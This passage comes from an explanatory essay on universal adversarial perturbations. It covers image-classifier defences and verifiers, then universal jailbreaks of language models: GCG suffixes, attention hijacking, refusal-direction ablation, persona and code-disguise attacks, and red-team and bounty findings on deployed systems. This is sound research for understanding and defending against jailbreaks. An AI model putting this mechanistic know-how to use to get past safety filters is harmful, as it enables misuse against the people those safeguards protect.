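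Ten perturbations are a small sample of those available, and the five that the same researchers compared for GoogLeNet had pairwise cosines of at most 0.1. If ten training perturbations are exactly perpendicular and an eleventh has a cosine of 0.1 with each, the ten together account for only 10 percent of the eleventh's squared length. A network trained to ignore those ten may still respond to the other 90 percent. If the boundaries also curve around the inputs in a shared subspace, almost any direction in that subspace gives the attacker another universal perturbation.

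*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that defences of this type overfit to a set of perturbations that stays fixed while the network changes. The remedy is to update the perturbations during training.

### One perturbation that changes with the network

Ordinary adversarial training looks for weights w that solve

min over w of E[maxᵥ L(w, x + v)],

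where L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. Training against universal perturbations swaps the average and the maximum, so the adversary has to use the same v for every image:

min over w of maxᵥ E[L(w, x + v)].

Computing the best v from scratch before each change to the weights would take far too long. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) therefore keep and update a single v throughout training. For each batch of images, they adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images, then move v one step to raise the batch's average loss and trim it to the size limit. This takes roughly twice as much computation as ordinary training.

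They tested the result on CIFAR-10, where each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The tailored attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated steps up the gradient and trims the perturbation to this limit after each step. The table gives the percentage of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Training | No attack | Universal attack | Tailored attack |
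|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 9.2 | 0.0 |
| Tailored perturbations, one step | 91.4 | 51.0 | 0.0 |
| Tailored perturbations, seven steps | 87.3 | 86.1 | 45.8 |
| Universal perturbation, sign-of-gradient steps | 93.5 | 91.8 | 17.2 |
| Universal perturbation, Adam steps | 94.3 | 91.6 | 2.6 |

The last network is the clearest case of per-input vulnerability without universal vulnerability. Perturbations tailored to each image make it misclassify 97 percent of images. The best universal perturbation that Shafahi and colleagues found makes it misclassify 8.4 percent, compared with 5.7 percent without any attack. Inferring from this network's per-input vulnerability that an effective universal perturbation of the same size exists would probably be a mistake.

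The 8.4 percent comes from a search, so a better search might find a stronger perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues tried to make their attack strong by capping the loss from each image. Without a cap, an attack that maximises the average loss can concentrate on making the network extremely wrong on a few images. They also used the 2016 method to attack the network trained with sign-of-gradient steps, but it did less damage, leaving accuracy at 93.3 percent.

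A network that resists any single perturbation may still be vulnerable to a short list of them. If 8.4 percent is the true maximum share of images that one perturbation can fool, an attacker needs at least 12 perturbations to cover the 97 percent that tailored attacks fool. The experiment doesn't show whether 12 would be close to enough.

The method also worked on ImageNet, with perturbations limited to 10 per colour value. An ordinary AlexNet classified 56.4 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 3.9 percent under a universal attack. After universal training, it classified 49.5 percent of unperturbed images correctly and 42.0 percent under attack. For a larger network, ResNet-101, universal training raised accuracy under universal attack from 7.2 to 74.4 percent. According to Shafahi and colleagues, no ImageNet model of the time could withstand perturbations of that size when they were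 tailored to each image.

*A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* describes a later extension that trains against a separate perturbation for each class, because a universal perturbation doesn't affect all classes equally. The survey reports that this improved robustness by a large margin.

### One perturbation for each small group

Mummadi and colleagues chose a compromise between one perturbation per image and one for the whole dataset. They split each training batch into groups of s images, which they call heaps, and compute one perturbation for each group. If R(s) is the average loss that this adversary can cause and Rᵤ is the loss from the best universal perturbation, then

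R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ Rᵤ.

Each inequality holds because splitting a group in two gives the adversary more freedom. The two halves can keep the perturbation they shared, or each can switch to a more damaging one. Setting s = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, which therefore also limits the damage from universal perturbations, but some of its effort is wasted on attacks that a universal attacker can't make. Using larger groups reduces this waste, and the computation takes no longer.

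On CIFAR-10, Mummadi and colleagues looked for the smallest universal perturbation that made a network misclassify 75 percent of images. For a network with standard training and 93 percent accuracy on unperturbed images, it changed colour values by up to 14.9 out of 255. Training with groups of 64 raised this to 22.7 with no loss of accuracy, and to 44.1 for a network with 90 percent accuracy. Standard adversarial training did almost as well, and its figures were about 5 lower at the same accuracy. Both methods beat the 2016 procedure.

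The two kinds of robustness came apart most clearly on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which the network has to label every pixel as road, pedestrian, building and so on. The attacker wanted the network to output the labels of one particular, unrelated street scene, with at least 95 percent of pixels matching. Mummadi and colleagues trained two networks with similar accuracy on unperturbed scenes and measured the smallest successful perturbations they could find:

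| Training | Tailored attack | Universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 11 | 62.5 |
| Shared adversarial training, groups of five | 5.9 | 111.7 |

Shared training made universal attacks harder and tailored attacks easier. A universal perturbation had to be about 6 times as large as a tailored one for the first network, and 19 times for the second. Besides group size, the networks differed in the size of the changes they were trained against, which was up to 8 for the first and up to 30 for the second. Mummadi and colleagues chose these settings because both reduced accuracy on unperturbed scenes by about the same amount.

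They attribute the result to what each kind of perturbation can do to a picture. A tailored perturbation can add features of the target scene and erase features of the original, such as the edges of a windowsill. A universal perturbation has to work on pictures with different contents, so it can't erase the windowsill and relies on adding features. Using shared perturbations therefore trains the network to resist added features but not erasure. This explanation is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that universal perturbations contain recognisable fragments of the target class.

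### Proofs that cover several inputs at once

Failed attacks can't prove that a network is safe, but a verifier can compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy, called certified accuracy, for every perturbation within the limit. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, built the first general verifier for universal perturbations. For each image xᵢ and each wrong label j, they bound the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the wrong one's, from below by a linear function of the perturbation:

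margin of xᵢ + v over label j ≥ aᵢⱼ·v + bᵢⱼ.

The network gives the right answer whenever this bound is positive for every wrong label. An ordinary verifier finds the worst v for each image separately. Zeng and colleagues instead use an optimisation program to find the single v that leaves the fewest images with positive bounds.

Take two images, one wrong label and a perturbation v that is just a number between −1 and 1. Let the bounds be

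v + 0.5 for the first image and −v + 0.5 for the second.

Each bound can fall to −0.5, so an ordinary verifier certifies neither image. But the first bound is negative only if v is below −0.5, and the second only if v is above 0.5. No v satisfies both conditions, so a shared perturbation can fool the network on at most one of the two images. The certified accuracy is therefore 50 percent instead of zero.

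The method raised certified accuracy from 40.7 to 52.0 percent for one handwritten-digit network, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, and from 28.7 to 33.0 percent for a CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 3/255. These figures are for samples of 100 images, but Zeng and colleagues also prove a statistical guarantee for the whole distribution. Using 1,000 digits, they conclude with at least 90 percent confidence that no universal perturbation of up to 6/255 per pixel can push a network's accuracy below 84.7 percent.

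Their verifier computes the linear bounds for each image separately and connects the images only through the shared v. Banerjee and Singh's program, RACoon, also connects the calculations inside the network. A verifier has to replace each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and the lower line can have any slope from 0 to 1. RACoon tunes these slopes for several images together to find the ones that best rule out a perturbation common to all of them. The table compares average certified accuracies, in percent, for some of Banerjee and Singh's networks, with Zeng and colleagues' method in the middle column.

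| Data and training | Limit | Each image separately | Shared perturbation | RACoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary | 0.08 | 38.5 | 48.0 | 54.0 |
| Digits, certified (IBP) | 0.13 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1/255 | 52.0 | 55.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, certified (IBP), small network | 6/255 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10, certified (IBP), medium network | 3/255 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 71.0 |

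Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a training method that makes a network easier to verify. Each figure is an average over ten random sets of 20 digits or 10 photographs. In a related test with 20 images of the digits 0 and 1, an ordinary verifier could guarantee only that a shared perturbation would cause at most 12 mistakes on average. RACoon guaranteed at most 3.

The gap between 17 and 39 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are lower bounds on accuracy under attack. An ordinary verifier may fail to certify an image even when it has no adversarial perturbation. A network is proven less vulnerable to universal perturbations than to tailored ones only if its certified accuracy under universal attack exceeds its measured accuracy under an actual tailored attack.

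Universally trained networks don't clearly pass this test. Xu and Singh certified only 0.87 percent accuracy for one whose ordinary accuracy was 94.28 percent. The network in the last row of Shafahi and colleagues' results has the same ordinary accuracy, and it still classified 2.6 percent of images correctly under tailored attack. So the evidence that it resists universal perturbations comes from failed attacks, although the low certified figure may reflect a weak verifier more than a weak network.

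Xu and Singh therefore designed CITRUS, a training method that produces networks suited to verification. For each image in a batch, CITRUS takes the perturbations tailored to the other images and trains the network to classify the image correctly under any perturbation in a small region around each one. It leaves out the image's own tailored perturbation, which would matter for per-input robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the resulting network had an ordinary accuracy of 63.1 percent and a certified accuracy of 39.9 percent against perturbations shared by five images.

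Putting each image's own perturbation back into training lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 points, to 50.2 percent, and barely changed certified accuracy against shared perturbations, at 40.1 percent. This result supports treating protection against per-image and shared perturbations as separate engineering goals. But even the network trained without per-image perturbations gets more than a third of unperturbed images wrong, whereas a network given universal adversarial training without a certificate gets about 6 percent wrong.

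Verification has advanced since then but remains limited to small networks. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, still call the verification of properties that link several inputs "much underexplored". When a verifier can't settle a problem, branch and bound divides it into cases with tighter bounds. The program RABBit already applies this method to universal perturbations by splitting on the state of individual neurons. Fukuda and colleagues split on the difference between a neuron's outputs in two runs of the network. This solved more problems than splitting on individual neurons, but they tested it on whether similar inputs always get similar outputs, so its benefit for universal perturbations is unknown. Banerjee and Singh say that RACoon, like other verifiers with deterministic guarantees, doesn't scale to networks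 trained on ImageNet, which are far smaller than a modern chatbot.

### Why the defences may not carry over to text

These defences concern small changes to images. Training forces universal perturbations to be larger to fool a network, but doesn't eliminate them. Mummadi and colleagues could still fool their hardened networks with plainly visible patterns. That is real progress for a camera system, since people may notice the pattern. A jailbreaker usually faces no comparable limit, and a chatbot that resists every short universal suffix may still fail against a long one.

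Training also needs a strong adversary. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, networks trained with a weaker rule for updating the perturbation remained relatively vulnerable. A strong adversary is harder to build for text, and if its search is poor, the chatbot learns to refuse only the attacks the search found. Training on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks would repeat the 2016 experiment in a harder setting, because there are far more possible texts than any collection can represent.

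The explanation for the Cityscapes result may not apply to suffixes either. Tailored image perturbations had an advantage because they could erase parts of the original image. A suffix, tailored or not, leaves the words of the request in place. If tailored and universal suffixes work in similar ways, a defence that stops one may have to stop the other, and removing universal vulnerability would be about as hard as removing per-input vulnerability.

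Defences against universal attacks are most useful when the attacker can't tailor the attack to each input. Mummadi and colleagues give the example of a translucent sticker on a camera lens, which adds the same pattern to every picture, including those the attacker never sees. A jailbreaker, however, knows the request in advance and can take the time to tailor an attack to it. Xu and Singh warn that their method could create a false sense of security where tailored attacks are feasible. Removing universal jailbreaks would still make misuse take more effort, since each new request would need its own search.

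This type of defence can still help when an attack pushes every input towards the same output, as jailbreaks push every request towards compliance. Mummadi and colleagues point out that images in a group pull a shared perturbation in different directions, which helps the defender. But their Cityscapes attack pushed every picture towards the same output, and shared training still raised the size of the universal perturbation the attack needed from 62.5 to 111.7. The min–max problem could also be applied to text, with x as a request and v as a suffix, and developers can place separate classifiers around a chatbot instead of changing its weights.

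## Whether jailbreaks of language models exploit one shared mechanism

If all of a chatbot's refusals pass through the same internal step, a suffix that jailbreaks it on one request by disabling that step will tend to work on others. But a jailbreak may work on only one request if different requests rely on different safeguards.

A simple model shows when a single mechanism would justify the step from per-input to universal vulnerability. Suppose that a chatbot computes a number a(x) for each request x and refuses if the number is c or more. Suppose also that a suffix s lowers this number by b(s), the same amount for every request. The suffix then jailbreaks the chatbot on x if

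a(x) − b(s) < c.

Any suffix strong enough for the request with the highest a(x) is strong enough for all the others, so the fooling sets are nested. If each of finitely many requests has a suffix that works, some suffix works on all of them. This is the earlier case of a one-sided attack on a flat boundary, with suffixes in place of vectors. The argument requires that a single number decide refusal and that a suffix lower it by the same amount for every request.

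### Suffixes computed for a single request

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how well suffixes tailored to one request work on others, using the 1,200 suffixes they had computed for Gemma 2 2B, a small chatbot from Google. They generated the suffixes with GCG, an automated search that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The suffixes came from 300 searches, each aimed at one request, and include intermediate results, so they are not 1,200 independent samples. The team paired each suffix with all 741 test requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts, and had a classifier grade how harmful and useful each reply was.

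Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the strongest on 20 to 60 percent. If each suffix had worked only on its own request, it would have succeeded on one in 741, or 0.13 percent. This chatbot is therefore very different from the earlier counterexample, in which every request has a separate suffix. The partial success rates are compatible with the simple model, in which a weak suffix breaks only the requests with a low a(x).

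Other chatbots gave very different results. In a smaller comparison, the average suffix computed for one request worked on 35 percent of requests for Qwen2.5 1.5B, 11 percent for Gemma 2 2B and 2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

### How a suffix can draw attention away from the request

Chat software inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the reply to mark where the assistant's turn begins. According to Ben-Tov and colleagues, a successful jailbreak suffix supplies most of the information that attention brings to these markers from earlier tokens, leaving little from the harmful request. They call this hijacking. The model can still answer the request, because each token of the reply can draw on the whole prompt.

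To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the markers. The jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text, such as the first words of the reply, stopped them only occasionally. When the researchers supplied an agreeable opening themselves, blocking the route through the markers still defeated more than 60 percent of the jailbreaks for most suffixes, which suggests that the route does more than make the model open with a word like "Sure".

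They also ran the test in reverse, with 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same request, but only one had jailbroken the model. Copying the attention output at the markers from the successful run into the failed one turned most of the failures into successes.

To measure hijacking, let Y be the vector that attention adds at the last marker in some layer, and let Yₛ be the part of it that comes from the suffix. The suffix's dominance is

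(Yₛ · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The dominance scores of all parts of the prompt add up to 1. GCG suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times those of other texts in the same position, including handwritten jailbreak instructions. Across 350 suffixes, dominance in one of Gemma's later layers had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the share of requests on which the suffix worked. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5, the correlation was 0.62. The relationship persisted among attempts that ended in refusal, so high dominance isn't just a by-product of success. But correlations of this size leave much of the variation in universality unexplained.

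Damping the strongest 1 percent of the attention contributions from the user's text to the markers weakened the attacks. On prompts chosen so that 60 percent of attacks succeeded without damping, the success rate fell to 9 percent for Gemma 2, 16 percent for Qwen2.5 and 24 percent for Llama 3.1, while scores on two general tests dropped by at most about 2 points. The suffixes came from searches against the undamped models, and a search against a damped model might find others that work. The explanation may also be specific to this type of suffix, since handwritten jailbreaks had much lower dominance.

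### Tailored and universal success on the same models

In 2023, Zou and colleagues found that a single suffix computed on two open models succeeded almost every time on several others, though markedly less often on one called ChatGLM. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) then built *HarmBench*, a common test on which they compared 18 attack methods across 33 models. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, list success rates from that comparison for both kinds of GCG suffix, in percent:

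| Model | No attack | One suffix for all requests | A suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 34.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 5.5 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 |

On the two Qwen models, the universal suffix succeeded about 90 percent as often as the tailored ones. On Llama 2 70B, the largest Llama 2 model, it succeeded only 15 percent as often. This might mean that Qwen's refusals share a weakness while Llama 2's mostly have separate ones. But the search may have missed better suffixes. On Llama 2 70B, a suffix transferred from other models succeeded on 15.2 percent of requests, nearly three times the rate of the universal suffix computed on the model itself.

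Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that a search for a suffix that jailbreaks a given request can fail even when one exists. They computed one suffix for each of 50 requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama 2, only 34 percent of the suffixes worked on their own request, but the best single suffix worked on 88 percent of the requests. On Llama 3, the figures were 2 and 18 percent. On all five models they tested, the best single suffix worked on more requests than the suffixes computed for each request.

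This would be impossible if the searches were perfect, since the best tailored attacks never do worse than a universal one. The tailored searches on Llama 2 therefore missed an existing attack for more than half of the requests. Huang and colleagues picked the best suffix using the same 50 requests they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones, but that doesn't affect the conclusion about these 50.

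On average, suffixes worked better across all 50 requests than on the ones they were computed for. Huang and colleagues give three possible reasons: results vary by chance from one search to the next, some requests lead to stronger suffixes than others, and the search tries to make one particular agreeable opening more likely, which is a poor substitute for its real goal. The simple model also predicts that tailoring a suffix to a request brings no advantage, because in that model a suffix is equally strong on every request. The experiment can't separate this explanation from poor searching.

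A failed search for jailbreaks can also make a defence look better than it is. Mazeika and colleagues trained a chatbot against GCG suffixes that they updated throughout. GCG's success rate on it was 5.9 percent, compared with 31.8 percent on Llama 2 7B. The training reduced the success of every attack they tried, but it helped less against attacks unlike GCG, including one that rewrites the request in ordinary language. If all jailbreaks depended on one mechanism and the training had repaired it, all the attacks should have failed. The uneven improvement suggests that the mechanisms overlap only partly. Across the whole comparison, every attack and every model did badly in at least one pairing.

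### A direction that controls refusal

Each layer of a language model represents each token in a prompt as a vector of activations, which is a long list of numbers. Arditi and colleagues compared a model's average activations on harmful requests with its average on harmless ones. In each of 13 open-weight chatbots, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, this comparison yielded a single direction that controls refusal. Removing the direction from the activations largely stopped the chatbots from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

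The same direction works across requests, so it is the kind of shared weakness inside the network that is assumed in the simple model. When Arditi and colleagues added one adversarial suffix to 128 harmful requests on Qwen 1.8B, the activations' component along the refusal direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. With the adversarial suffix, the eight attention heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This agrees with Ben-Tov and colleagues' account, in which the model fails to produce its refusal signal because attention has moved away from the harmful words. However, this experiment tested only one adversarial suffix on one small model.

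The direction doesn't explain every refusal. After it was removed, the Llama 2 models complied with 61 to 80 percent of HarmBench requests without their default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, but only 4 to 23 percent with it. Arditi and colleagues add that it is unclear what the direction represents, and that it could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

### Different routes past refusal

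Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found evidence in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* that very different jailbreaks share a mechanism. They studied 25 types of jailbreak, including role-play, requests in Italian and meaningless suffixes, on four chatbots. For each effective type, they computed a vector, the average change that type makes to the model's activations. Subtracting one type's vector also made other types much less successful. Among jailbreaks that had previously succeeded, the average success rate fell to between 0 and 14 percent, depending on the model and the vector. With random vectors of the same length, it was 57 to 71 percent.

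This result shows that one correction can stop many jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence that the jailbreaks share a mechanism. A correction strong enough to restore refusal could stop all of them even if each bypassed refusal in a different way.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached the opposite conclusion. From 10,800 jailbreak attempts made with 35 methods, they infer that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. They trained probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the jailbreak will succeed. On methods included in training, the probes were right at least about 70 to 80 percent of the time. On a method left out of training, their average accuracy was typically below 70 percent, and many did worse than random guessing.

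But a probe could do well on familiar methods just by recognising each one and learning how often it works, which would not help with a new method. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a related warning that linear directions can pick up superficial cues in the wording instead of its meaning. A probe's failure on new methods therefore doesn't rule out a common mechanism. Jailbreaks could also rely on different features of the prompt and still suppress the same refusal signal.

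Later work separates at least two steps in refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the request, and by whether the model will refuse at the last token of the whole prompt. To check that these signals differ, they asked the model, after each harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while pushing along the refusal direction generally didn't. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong.

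Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, compared how three successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B affect the two signals before the reply begins:

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning the chatbot a persona | Active | Suppressed |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Active |
| Disguising the request as computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The second row is hard to explain if a single direction determines whether the model refuses, because the jailbreak succeeds even though the refusal signal is active. The table also suggests why some jailbreaks generalise more easily than others. A persona can be a fixed text that suppresses refusal for any request without changing the request itself. An attack that rewrites a request to look harmless needs new wording each time.

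Chua and colleagues found the same separation between harmfulness and refusal in five model families. They also found that the harmfulness signal returns while the model writes a harmful answer, though more weakly for requests disguised as code. Their defence trains the model to activate both signals together on harmful requests, so an attack has to suppress both. The defence cut the average success rate of four attacks by a factor of about 4.7 on each of two models.

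### Several directions that each work on many requests

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, challenge the idea that refusal has only one direction. In every model they tested, they found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. A cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₖbₖ, with no λ negative,

where the vectors b₁ to bₖ are perpendicular to one another. Directions throughout such a cone can control refusal, although more of them work poorly as the number of dimensions grows.

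Removing one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, so perpendicular directions may not be separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions where removing either one leaves the other's strength unchanged in every layer, and found several. Each new direction had less effect than the one before, but removing several together had more effect than removing one, as expected if they belong to different mechanisms.

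These findings contradict the claim that refusal has a single direction, but they aren't evidence against universal vulnerability. Each direction affects many requests, so each is a further shared weakness. Universal vulnerability would be less likely if refusals of different requests depended on different mechanisms, for example one for weapons and another for fraud.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction in activation space for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of help with crimes and of tasks the model can't do. Most pairs had cosines between 0.4 and 0.6, and a few were nearly perpendicular. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models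 refused, for example with a legal disclaimer or an expression of confusion.

Removing directions gave different results. On Gemma 2, removing any one of the 11 single-category directions reversed at most 14.1 percent of the refusals in a common set of harmful prompts. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 81.1 percent. On Llama 3, the best single-category direction reversed 39.1 percent and the mixed one 69.5 percent. On Qwen, the figures were 73.5 and 87.1 percent.

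A direction computed for one kind of refusal can therefore generalise poorly to other kinds, even when another direction works on nearly all of them. Similarly, in image classifiers, a perturbation tailored to one photograph works far less well on other photographs than a universal perturbation of the same length. So a universal jailbreak may exist even when jailbreaks tailored to single requests fail on others.

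Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features. They found that many kinds of refusal share a core of features, while other features are specific to one or a few kinds. Their three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they caution that larger models may separate the mechanisms more.

### From a shared direction to a shared text

Even a perfect refusal direction would not guarantee a universal jailbreak in text. If r is the direction, s a suffix and x·s the request followed by the suffix, the two claims are

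∃r ∀x: the model complies with x when r is removed from its activations,

∃s ∀x: the model complies with x·s.

A model may stop refusing when a researcher removes the refusal direction r from its activations, but this doesn't imply that some text can have the same effect. The researcher edits the activations directly, at every layer and token, removing however much of r each request produces. Someone typing text can only choose the tokens from which the network computes its activations. If the length is limited, there are finitely many texts, so they can produce only finitely many of the possible activation vectors, and perhaps none of these has a low enough refusal signal. A text that does suppress the signal might also garble the request, so that the model gives a useless answer.

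The effect of a suffix can also depend on the request. In the simple model, b(s) then becomes b(x, s), and the fooling sets may no longer be nested. Suppose a chatbot complies with either of two requests once its refusal signal falls by 3. One suffix lowers the signal by 5 on the first request and by 1 on the second, and another suffix does the reverse. Both requests are vulnerable and both suffixes suppress the same direction, but neither works on both requests.

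Text can suppress at least some of these directions. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that suppress one of their independent directions and found some that jailbroke the model 36 percent of the time, about as often as removing the direction itself. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suppressed the refusal direction across 128 requests. Hijacking could explain why a suffix's effect might vary little between requests, because the wording of the request has less influence at the markers if the suffix supplies most of the information there.

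Even so, the strongest of Ben-Tov and colleagues' suffixes failed on about 40 percent of requests. Either no suffix was strong enough for the hardest requests, or the suffixes affected different requests differently. Their 900,000 test results could help distinguish these explanations. If each suffix is equally strong on every request, the stronger of any two suffixes should succeed on every request that the weaker one does. Pairs in which each suffix succeeds on many requests where the other fails would be evidence against a single shared mechanism that affects every request equally.

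## What tests of deployed systems show about universal jailbreaks

Laboratory studies of refusal mostly use open-weight models with no safeguards beyond their training. Commercial chatbots usually also have separate classifiers that check requests and replies, and their developers can suspend accounts and fix weaknesses after launch. Companies and one government institute now pay experts to attack these systems, a practice called red teaming, and to look for universal jailbreaks in particular. The experts keep finding them, but "universal" has several meanings in this work, most of them looser than one fixed text that works on every request.

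### What testers count as universal

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems, often in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes universal jailbreaks as attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. A companion post, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, describes them as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request categories. Neither description requires the attack to be a fixed text or sets a minimum success rate.

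*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in one domain and extracts highly detailed harmful information. The definition in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses, sounds stricter because the technique must work "regardless of the input prompt". In practice, though, the company judges the technique on a set of biological questions.

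OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-5.6 models, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), describes universal jailbreaks as those that succeed across many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

OpenAI's condition about redesign matters because the definition by Sharma and colleagues includes the word "automated" and, read literally, could cover a program that runs a new search for every request. Under that reading, a universal jailbreak would require only per-input vulnerability and a practical way to search.

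Some bounties pay more for a universal jailbreak than for a set of separate ones. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten test questions answered with a single prompt, each time from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. In a public contest the same year, Anthropic offered $20,000 and $10,000 for the corresponding results. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for one.

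These tests use few questions, only five in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). If the questions were a random sample of forbidden requests, a jailbreak that works on 55 percent of requests would pass all five about 5 percent of the time, and one that works on 74 percent would pass ten equally often. Passing five questions is therefore decent evidence that a jailbreak works on more than half of requests, and passing ten is decent evidence that it works on more than three quarters. The true rate may be lower, since attackers who see the questions can tailor their prompts to them. But a jailbreak that works on 90 percent of requests, which most of these definitions would count as universal, would fail on at least one of ten questions 65 percent of the time.

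Developers care whether a jailbreak is universal because serious misuse takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues consider an attacker who has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a scientific process and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. OpenAI argues similarly that hacking with an AI agent takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that the attacker's effort grows exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. That claim seems too strong, because if the separate jailbreaks take similar effort, the total grows only in proportion to their number. The chance of getting through every exchange without a failure does shrink exponentially, which matters most if the developer bans accounts after a few failures.

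None of these definitions requires a jailbreak to work on more than one model. Researchers who call an attack universal because it succeeds on many models are describing transfer.

### A universal jailbreak in every system tested

By December 2025, the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

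It is easy to misread this finding as saying that one jailbreak works everywhere. With m for a model, s for a strategy and x for a request, it has the form

∀m ∃s ∀x: s works on x when the attacker uses it on m,

where "∀x" means most requests in some range. Moving ∃s to the front would be another quantifier shift.

Finding these jailbreaks has become harder for some systems. The Institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

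Progress is uneven, and some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the Institute, put the time needed for a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training and switch off the filters. Greater capability gave little protection. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a standard test of scientific knowledge accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in their resistance to attack. The Institute attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

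Safeguards on these systems differ between categories of request, so a jailbreak that works in one category may not work in all of them. For example, a company may build a monitor only for biological requests, and an attack that works in every other category may fail on those. The Institute also found that safeguards within a category missed some requests, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

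The Institute's record is strong evidence that deployed systems have universal jailbreaks, as the Institute defines them, but much weaker evidence that they have them *because* each request has a jailbreak. Every system in the sample had both kinds of vulnerability, so the sample can't show whether one leads to the other. Both could have a common cause. For example, if a single filter checks every reply, a flaw in that filter may expose many requests at once. The Institute's published times are all for universal jailbreaks, so they don't show how much more work a universal jailbreak takes than an attack on one request.

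### Constitutional classifiers

A better test would look for systems in which every request has a jailbreak but no single jailbreak works for all of them. Anthropic's experiments with constitutional classifiers come closest. Sharma and colleagues placed two classifiers around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One checked the user's input, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The researchers trained both on examples that language models generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is allowed and forbidden.

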